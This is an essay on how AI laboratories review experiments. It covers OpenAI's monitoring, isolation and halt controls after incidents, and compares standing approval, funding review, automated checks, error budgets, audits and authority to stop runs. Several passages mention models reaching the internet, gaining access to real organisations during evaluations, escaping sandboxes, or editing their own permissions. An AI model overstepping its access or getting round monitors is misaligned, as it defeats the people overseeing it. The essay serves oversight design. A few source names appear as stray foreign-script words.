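
Several reviewers with vetoes also catch more mistakes than one, up to a point. If three reviewers each had a 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw (again, the numbers are invented) and judged independently, at least one would notice it 87.5% of the time. If each also wrongly rejected 5% of safe runs, together they would reject about 14%. But the reviewers all read the same case, so they are likely to miss the same things. The dissenting report is therefore probably more valuable than another signature, provided its writer has time to examine the evidence and does not depend on the training team's goodwill.

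Under the guidelines, senior leaders in charge of training are responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews reflect this. A leader whose career depends only on better models has little reason to spend a week improving the safety case. Leaders may avoid reporting incidents that could count against them, but records they cannot alter should make this harder.

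The guidelines also call for the affected training to stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This would probably not have helped on 20 September, when a person started checking after three minutes and the delay came later. A new discovery that undermines a safety case, such as a security weakness, should also trigger a plan to pause every run that relies on that safety case. Otherwise a run could continue for weeks after its reviewers had stopped believing the argument for its safety.

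Stopping a run doesn't remove what it has already produced. A model may have generated training data for other models or graded their answers. 凤凰网 mentions a recommendation that laboratories be able to find every such use of a misaligned model's output so they can remove its effects.

### Three stages of review

In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

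| Stage | How people use the model | Main protection | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and experiments in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, with access to the internet, Slack and OpenAI's code | Alignment, monitoring, and filters for dangerous requests | More safety tests, simulated attacks, a look back at earlier alerts, and outside testing for the most capable models |
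| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it | Alignment, filters, and investigations after the fact | None, since this is the last stage |

According to 日本時事新聞, most research experiments at OpenAI do not need a new human safety review. Researchers work in an isolated environment while automated systems monitor them, and the long review happens when a model is about to leave that environment. Staff use is itself an important step, because a model with access to company code can cause damage before any customer sees it.

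OpenAI gives three reasons for being especially strict during research. The models have not finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes use them on a larger scale than the public can, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person reads one by one.

OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection. If the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically calls the security staff and stops the job, so nobody has to make the decision that took so long in September. OpenAI has also built a central "Control Room" that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop. If the Control Room fails, frontier models stop producing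 output.

Researchers don't have to write this safeguard into each experiment, so it should add little to their cycle time. The separation from the internet is more of a nuisance, especially for research on models that search the web. In 2016, OpenAI chose convenience over stricter isolation for its cluster, but ten years later it was rebuilding its research systems to put isolation first.

### Rules, recommendations and proposals

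These plans do not yet bind everyone. OpenAI wrote "should" in its September guidelines, although 卜 describes them as requirements. The company said it was putting the guidelines into practice internally and expected them to change.

| Measure | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of frontier training and evaluations with tools, and the 30-minute rule | In force by 18 August |
| Frontier training without internet access, automatic stops and the 35-second halt | In force by 18 November |
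| Safety review between the three stages | A requirement, as OpenAI described it in November |
| Safety cases, dissenting reports, vetoes and responsibility in performance reviews | Recommended in September, with OpenAI introducing them and still writing the formal framework |
| Safety thresholds shared by competing laboratories | Proposed |

OpenAI's strongest commitments are mostly technical. The measures that would let one person stop another's project were less settled, and they are the most likely to cause arguments.

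### Reasons for doubt

OpenAI introduced these checks after an accident, although it already had a policy for dangerous capabilities. In late July, the founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading of the policy, the models in the Hugging Face incident had reached its highest danger level. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this, but it called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI said it was rewriting the policy, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. If the models had reached the highest level, the policy's age was only part of the problem, because someone also had to decide that the policy applied.

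Most of the evidence about the new checks comes from OpenAI, including the estimate of monitoring costs, the timings from September and the account of how well the controls work. The company has reasons to emphasise the expense, which makes it look responsible, and to present the safeguards as effective. METR and Redwood Research did publish their own investigations of the July incident, which is more outside scrutiny than most companies accept.

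In a letter of 9 September, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) accused OpenAI of putting the performance and profit of its models first by making changes that could make abuse harder to detect and similar investigations harder to carry out. He was not satisfied with voluntary measures and called for mandatory independent audits.

OpenAI has since brought in more outside evaluators. On 16 November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would begin evaluating its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. It could provide the independent evidence that has been missing so far, though the assessors work on terms agreed with OpenAI.

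In 2026 OpenAI split up its Preparedness team, which had assessed catastrophic risks. Goryachev criticised the decision on a personal blog, connecting it with OpenAI's preparations to sell shares and noting that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left during the same restructuring. Goryachev objected that when all senior people share a responsibility, nobody in particular has it. The September guidelines partly address this by giving a veto to named posts, including the head of safety, but reviewers still need expert staff to find the problems that would justify a veto.

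OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety-case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking to the press and said they had acted within the company's norms. This is only their side of the dispute. If they are right about their former colleagues' fear, dissenting reports may suffer, because an employee who fears for their job will hesitate to tell a powerful team that its flagship run is unsafe.

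Anthropic, by contrast, considered a pause on its most capable models unnecessary as long as its safeguards kept working, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It argued that these safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, and pointed to a 186-page risk report. Safeguards that work are in principle the better outcome, since a laboratory loses less research time if it doesn't have to stop and repair them.

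But Anthropic's safeguards had not worked everywhere. eWeek reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in which their models gained access to real organisations during evaluations, and Anthropic had stopped testing its AI on cybersecurity problems in August. Anthropic's argument may still be correct about training if the weaknesses were confined to those tests, but it does not show that a company can rely on its safeguards to make pauses unnecessary.

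On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) described the company's call for common thresholds, at which every leading laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI said its own pause in training and evaluation had put it at a competitive disadvantage. It has an obvious interest in rules that would impose similar delays on its rivals, but the rules would also reduce the disadvantage to any laboratory of stopping when it should. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on how well people can monitor a model, and has left open where to set it and what a laboratory would have to do to pass.

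## Which forms of safety review can keep pace with experiments?

Most research experiments at OpenAI now start without a new human review, because the company has already reviewed the environment they run in. Other organisations have handled fast-changing work in comparable ways, by approving a whole class of changes in advance, examining a plan before anyone funds it, reviewing only the cases a program picks out, or checking the records afterwards. All of these take less of researchers' time than a review before every experiment, but they let through some hazards that such a review might catch.

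### Standing approval for a class of changes

Under standing approval, a reviewer approves a defined class of experiments once, and each experiment within the limits can then start without a new review. Medical regulation has a well-developed version of this. A company that sells AI software for reading scans may want to retrain it whenever it has more data. In the United States, the company generally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before any change that could significantly affect the software's safety or effectiveness. It can avoid repeated submissions by asking the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the software.

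According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should have three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, such as retraining on new data of the same kind or accepting images from another make of scanner. The FDA recommends including only a few changes, each specific enough to test.
2. The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data.
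3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

When the company later wants to make a change, it checks whether the plan lists that change and whether the updated software has passed the tests in the protocol. If both are true, it records the change and releases the update without a new submission. If the software fails a test, the company will probably need a new submission. A significant change that isn't in the plan usually needs one too. A company that departs from its plan generally can't legally sell the device, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order. The FDA also expects to review most changes to the plan itself. The FDA's 2025 version of the guidance keeps the same three parts.

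*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, which are the shares of people with and without the disease that it classifies correctly. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also had to show that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

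Few companies use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined the AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 devices, or 5.4%, had a plan. This may be partly because the FDA issued its final guidance late in that period, but Dabek and colleagues think there are also unidentified barriers. Their count doesn't show whether devices with plans improve faster or harm fewer patients, so the best evidence for standing approval is that a cautious regulator accepts it for products that can injure people.

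An AI laboratory could write a similar plan. The plan might let a team train an existing model for up to 500 GPU hours per run, on listed datasets and without internet access, as long as the model stays below a set score on a hacking test. Suppose the approval takes three working days and covers 200 experiments (these numbers, like those in the later laboratory examples, are invented). The approval then adds only about seven minutes per experiment, even if the team does no other work while it waits.

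A device company knows what it wants to change, but a researcher often doesn't know what next week's experiment will be. A laboratory would therefore do better to approve limits on what the model can do and access than to approve a list of experiment ideas. Researchers could then explore freely within those limits. The laboratory would also need to limit the total amount of change, because many small permitted changes can add up to a model that nobody reviewed. To address this problem, the FDA recommends that device companies test planned changes together as well as separately.

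It is harder to decide how widely to draw the limits. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an FDA plan doesn't give software blanket permission to keep learning by itself, or let a company replace the model without restriction. The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defines at the first assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. A laboratory that defined its class as "routine training experiments" could fit almost anything into it.

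### Review before the money arrives

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review panel reviews some AI projects before their experiments begin. Michael Bernstein, who teaches students about velocity, leads it with several colleagues. Applicants to a participating grant programme write a short statement of the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and explain how they will reduce them. After the programme chooses the proposals it wants to fund, at least two academics read each one and score their concern from 1 to 5. They send comments to every team, and some teams must reply before they receive the money.

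*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year, in which the panel reviewed 41 proposals. All six large projects and ten of the 35 smaller ones had to reply to the panel, which eventually supported all 41. On the smaller projects, panelists most often raised harm to particular groups (11 projects), a lack of diversity among the people designing and using the technology (8), and the chance that someone would use it to do harm (8). On 26 of the 35, they raised a risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

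One team wanted to build a sensor that measures people's stress at work. The researchers recognised that oppressive employers or governments might use it for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked which design features would protect people, and after more discussion the researchers agreed to explain the sensor's privacy protections in every paper about it. The agreement was a modest gain, because employers who want to monitor staff can ignore the papers.

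Twenty-three of the 35 lead researchers on the smaller projects answered a survey. Of these, 58% said that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. But among those who hadn't had to reply to the panel, 37% would take part only if the programme required it. In interviews, only four of 16 people could name a concrete change they had made, though one was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Another said the comments might have changed the project if the team hadn't already collected its data. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure attitudes before the review, and a few researchers had applied to the programme partly because of the review.

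By November 2024, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, for projects worth over $67 million, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI. Bias was a concern in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. While writing its statement, one team that planned to predict how toxic new chemicals would be realised that the same software could help someone design poisons. The researchers consulted government, industry and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and went back to the panel voluntarily. Their questions led the panel to develop guidance on the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The review has lasted and grown, but the letter gives no new figures on how often it changes projects.

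A review like this adds almost no time to an iteration cycle because it happens once per project. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could attach one to other resources they allocate, such as new staff positions. Compute would be another obvious candidate. The review would catch a project whose purpose is dangerous but miss most accidents. Google mistakenly penalized a model's reasoning because of a setting that no funding proposal would have mentioned. Plans also change after funding, and Stanford planned to look at projects again only once a year.

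### Checks and defaults in the launch tools

An automated check is a test, built into research tools, that lets a run start, blocks it or sends it to a person. A natural place for one is the job specification that researchers at laboratories such as Ai2 already submit. The specification could name the model, the tools it may use and the network connections it needs, and a program could compare these with the laboratory's rules in under a second.

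The rules might let a run start at once if it uses a small model without tools. They might block a run in which a frontier model can execute code on a machine with an internet connection, and require a person to review any run that changes how a frontier model is graded or monitored.

A specification can be wrong, so the check should also test the environment the model will run in. Before the model starts, the launch tool can try to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox and stop the launch if it succeeds. It can also inspect a few examples of what the grader will receive and issue a warning if they contain the model's written reasoning. Tests like these could have caught the faults at Google and Anthropic before training began.

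Safe defaults protect people who forget to think about a setting. If runs have no internet access unless someone requests it, a hurried researcher gets the safer setting without doing anything. The launch tool can require a reason for each request. The laboratory also has to keep the rules where an AI agent can't edit them, since an agent that writes code could otherwise change its own permissions.

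Automated checks catch only the hazards that somebody has written a rule for. A program can detect an open network connection much more easily than it can tell that a harmless-looking task will teach a model to deceive people. Cases like the second need a person, so the laboratory has to decide how many runs a person should review.

### Sending 2% of runs to a person

Suppose 50 researchers start 1,000 two-hour experiments a week. An automated check sends 2% of the experiments to a reviewer, who takes eight working hours to answer. Twenty experiments then wait eight hours and the other 980 start immediately, so the average wait is 0.02 × 8 = 0.16 hours, or just under ten minutes.

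If the check sends a fraction f of experiments to a review that takes r hours, and each experiment takes t hours, researchers keep this share of their output:

t / (t + f × r)

In this case the share is 2 / 2.16, or about 93%, so the laboratory loses about 7% of its throughput. It would lose 80% if it sent every experiment to the same reviewer.

The formula doesn't include how accurately the check selects hazardous runs. A check that picked 20 runs at random would cause the same delay and nearly always miss the hazardous one. The next table covers 10,000 runs, of which ten are hazardous, and assumes that the reviewer stops nine in ten of the hazardous runs that reach review.

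| Hazardous runs that the check misses | Hazardous runs sent to review | Hazardous runs that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 5 | 5.5 |
| 98% (random choice) | 0.2 | 9.8 |

A laboratory that advertises a 7% delay could therefore match any of these rows. If its check misses half of the ten hazardous runs, five would go ahead even with a perfect reviewer. Lowering the threshold to send more runs to review may help, but sending 10% would reduce throughput by 29%. Improving the check would usually be better than flagging more runs.

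Screening also makes review look more sensible to researchers. In the earlier example, a reviewer who saw all 10,000 runs and wrongly stopped 2% of the harmless ones would block about 200 of them. With the same error rate, a reviewer who saw only 200 runs, nine of them hazardous, would block about four harmless runs and eight hazardous ones, so most of the stops would be correct. The true error rate would probably be higher, because the check would send the reviewer the harmless runs that look most suspicious.

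The average wait doesn't show how unevenly delays can fall. If all 20 flagged runs come from five researchers, a fifth of their experiments go to review and they lose 44% of their throughput, while the other 45 researchers lose nothing. People who study deception or hacking would probably be among the five, and standing approval for their usual methods would help them most. An agent running five-minute experiments would lose about two-thirds of its throughput even if 2% were flagged, unless it could work on something else while it waited.

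The laboratory also needs enough reviewers. If each review takes eight hours of work, 20 reviews a week would fully occupy four people and a queue would soon form, so five or six reviewers would be safer.

### An allowance for tolerable failures

Google limits changes to its online services by counting failures instead of reviewing every release. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that, beyond a certain point, making a service more reliable slows down new features and raises costs without helping users much, since they can't tell its rare failures from those of their phone network. Google therefore sets a target below 100% for each service and treats the remainder as an allowance, called an error budget:

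error budget = 1 − reliability target

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives the example of an online game that aims to handle 99.9% of requests successfully. If it receives a million requests in four weeks, 1,000 of them may fail. Developers can release new versions while failures stay within that limit. If failures exceed it, releases stop until the service is back on target, except for security fixes and the most urgent repairs. Any single incident that accounts for more than 20% of the permitted failures requires a written investigation.

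This method adds no delay until something goes wrong, and developers who release careless changes lose the freedom to release more. *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020) argues that it also ends a familiar standoff, in which developers push for change and the people who run the service put up barriers. In the survey it reports, 46% of respondents worked at companies with such reliability targets, though most of those companies had used them for less than three years. The survey measures adoption, so the main evidence that the method works is Google's own experience. Google Cloud (2018) calls a release freeze a drastic last resort and suggests first moving an agreed share of developers' time from new features to reliability.

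An allowance for failures makes sense when they are frequent, small and roughly equal, as when a game fails to load. In the invented laboratory, a 99.9% target for 1,000 runs a week would allow one hazardous run a week. The laboratory has one a week, so its managers could report that they were meeting the target. If one of those runs leaked a frontier model's parameters, freezing the next run wouldn't undo the leak. Google's *Lessons Learned from Other Industries* describes air traffic control, where a failure can kill people, as relying on defence in depth, or several layers of protection.

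A laboratory could reasonably set an allowance for crashed jobs or incomplete records. An allowance for near misses, such as sandbox escapes that monitoring stopped in time, would be riskier. Teams close to the limit would have a reason not to report them, and those reports may be the laboratory's best warning.

### Audits and the people who carry out reviews

An after-the-fact audit examines all experiments or a sample of them once they have started or finished, so nobody has to wait for it. If auditors in the invented laboratory look at a random 5% of runs, they have a 5% chance each week of finding the hazardous one. Over 50 weeks they have a 92% chance of finding at least one, but they can expect to miss 47 or 48 of the 50. Audits are therefore much better at uncovering a repeated fault than at catching a single event. Redwood Research's estimate that 100 random examples would have exposed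 Anthropic's larger training error depended on the error affecting 8% of examples.

Auditors can also look for hazardous runs that the automated check let through, but this will take a long time if such runs are rare. A faster method is to submit 100 fake requests that the check should flag. If it misses ten, its true miss rate for requests of that kind is probably between 5% and 18%. This estimate will be too low for hazards that the people who wrote the fakes didn't think of.

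Problems found late may go unfixed. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) studied papers that reviewers for ICLR, a major machine learning conference, had flagged on ethical grounds. It compared 446 that were rejected or withdrawn with their later public versions.

| Change related to the ethical concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| None visible | 217 |
| Mainly wording | 153 |
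| Methods, procedures or both | 76 |

In 83% of cases, the authors changed nothing relevant or changed only how they described the work. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection. The study leaves out accepted papers and may miss projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag, so it could understate the effect of flagging. Even so, its findings are a reason not to rely on audits alone. Nishi and colleagues recommend earlier review and a rule that authors disclose previous flags when they resubmit. A laboratory has more power than a conference, and could refuse to renew a team's standing approval until it has dealt with the auditor's findings.

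Deadlines for reviewers help researchers plan, and DORA's surveys of software teams suggest that being able to plan is valuable in itself. But the laboratory has to decide what happens when a reviewer is late. If the run then starts automatically, difficult cases are the most likely to go ahead without review, because they take longest to judge. It is safer to keep the run blocked and pass the request to a second reviewer. An error budget would work well for late answers. If more than, say, 5% are late in a month, the laboratory hires another reviewer.

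A reviewer who works inside a research team can often avoid delaying it by reviewing the next experiment while the current one runs. The reviewer also hears about changes of plan that nobody records on a form. Google tries to get a similar benefit in its services. TechBeacon's *SRE in practice* reports that the company avoids a hard boundary between software developers and the engineers responsible for reliability, so that each group understands the other's work. The comparison is loose, since neither group's main job is to block the other's work. An embedded reviewer may come to share the team's hopes for an experiment and find it awkward to block a friend's work. Stanford's panelists write their first comments anonymously to protect relations with colleagues, but an embedded reviewer could not be anonymous. At the very least, somebody outside the team should decide the reviewer's pay and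 promotion.

Authority to stop a run doesn't delay experiments until someone uses it, but it is useful only if people can act before the harm is done. If an agent takes one action every ten seconds and monitoring takes 15 minutes to detect a problem, the agent will have taken 90 actions by then. A halt within 35 seconds, the limit OpenAI set itself, allows three or four more, whereas a decision that takes two and a half hours allows 900. Once a laboratory can halt a run within 35 seconds, it gains more from detecting problems sooner than from halting faster.

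Staff will hesitate to use this authority if a mistake has serious consequences. Training software can save a model's state every hour, so a mistaken stop wastes at most an hour of computing plus the time to restart. Managers should also make clear that nobody will be punished for an honest false alarm.

| Design | Delay to an ordinary experiment | Hazards it catches best | Hazards it misses | Evidence |
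|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing approval | Minutes, when spread over the class | Known risks of familiar work | Effects nobody foresaw when setting the limits | FDA plans for 43 devices, without results for patients |
| Review before funding | Almost none | Misuse, bias and harm to groups | Accidents and later changes of plan | Surveys and interviews at Stanford |
| Automated checks | Seconds, or hours if a person has to look | Unsafe settings and connections | Anything without a rule | Past accidents that a check could have caught |
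| Error budget | None until failures exceed it | Frequent small failures | Rare severe ones | Google's long use of it for online services |
| Audit of a sample | None | Repeated faults | Most single events | Discouraging results from ethics flags on papers |
| Reviewer inside the team | Little | Flaws in a plan before the run | Mistakes that the reviewer and the team share | A loose comparison with Google's engineers |
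| Authority to stop a run | None until someone uses it | Visible harm that builds up | Sudden or hidden harm | OpenAI's account of its own incidents |

A laboratory can combine several of these forms of review, but it shouldn't assume that their misses are independent. If an automated check misses 10% of hazardous runs and monitoring misses 20%, together they miss only 2% if the misses are independent. If both rely on the same list of known dangers, together they may miss as many as 10%.

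### Where slow judgement is still necessary

All of these designs work better when someone has a fair idea of what could go wrong. Nobody has much idea before a first-of-a-kind experiment, such as the first test of a far more capable model or the first time a model gets control of a new kind of tool. The limits in a standing approval and the rules in an automated check both come from earlier work. Experience can also mislead people about irreversible harm. If each run had a 1% chance of disaster, ten runs would still pass without one about 90% of the time.

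In these cases, a few knowledgeable people need time to think about the experiment and the power to refuse it. They may ask for a smaller version first, have someone spend several days trying to break the sandbox, or wait for evidence that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI's proposed safety cases are an attempt at this kind of review.

Slow reviews needn't slow a laboratory much if they are rare. Suppose a laboratory does 50,000 runs a year and holds ten of them for a 40-hour working week of review each. That adds 400 hours of waiting, or an average of about 29 seconds per run. The ten teams affected will notice the delay, but it gives the other teams no reason to object.

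Choosing the right ten for slow review is much harder than finding the time to review them. A simple rule would select any experiment that involves a new level of capability, a new kind of access, a new way of grading or monitoring frontier models, or an irreversible effect outside the laboratory. Reviewers could quickly pass the selected experiments that prove routine. After several experiments of a new kind have gone as predicted, the laboratory could grant standing approval for more of them, and withdraw it after a surprise. It should be much slower to grant standing approval where the possible harm is permanent.

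### Will review that fits the pace be weakened to fit it?

A sceptic could accept this arithmetic and still expect the review to fail. Once a laboratory has promised that review will reduce researchers' throughput by only 7%, it has a reason to weaken the review whenever the slowdown grows. Suppose AI agents increase the 1,000 weekly runs to 10,000, but the laboratory still has reviewers for only 20. Reviewers can then handle just 0.2% of runs, so someone will probably raise the check's threshold until it flags no more than that. The average wait falls to about a minute, which looks like an improvement, but more hazardous runs go ahead without anyone having decided that they should. The reported cut in OpenAI's testing time, from months to days, suggests that this pressure is real.

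Slow review also weakens under the same pressure. Reviewers who face 1,000 requests a week will start approving them after a glance, and researchers will combine or split their experiments to avoid the queue. The review will still look as strict as ever on paper. If people track how often a review process misses problems, they at least have a chance to notice it weakening.

A laboratory can make it harder for managers to speed up review by flagging less if it sets the acceptable miss rate before it discusses delay. It might require the check to catch 95 of every 100 fake hazardous requests, with new fakes each month. If runs then increase tenfold, managers have to improve the check, hire reviewers or accept longer waits. They should also need permission from someone who doesn't benefit from faster research before they loosen any limit, much as a device company needs the FDA's permission to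 change its plan.

The strength of these rules depends on who can overrule them. A device company that ignores its plan risks losing the right to sell the product, because the FDA has legal authority over it. A laboratory that writes its own limits can also rewrite them, and will be most tempted to do so when a rival is ahead. Unless someone outside the research leadership can block those changes, the sceptic is probably right.
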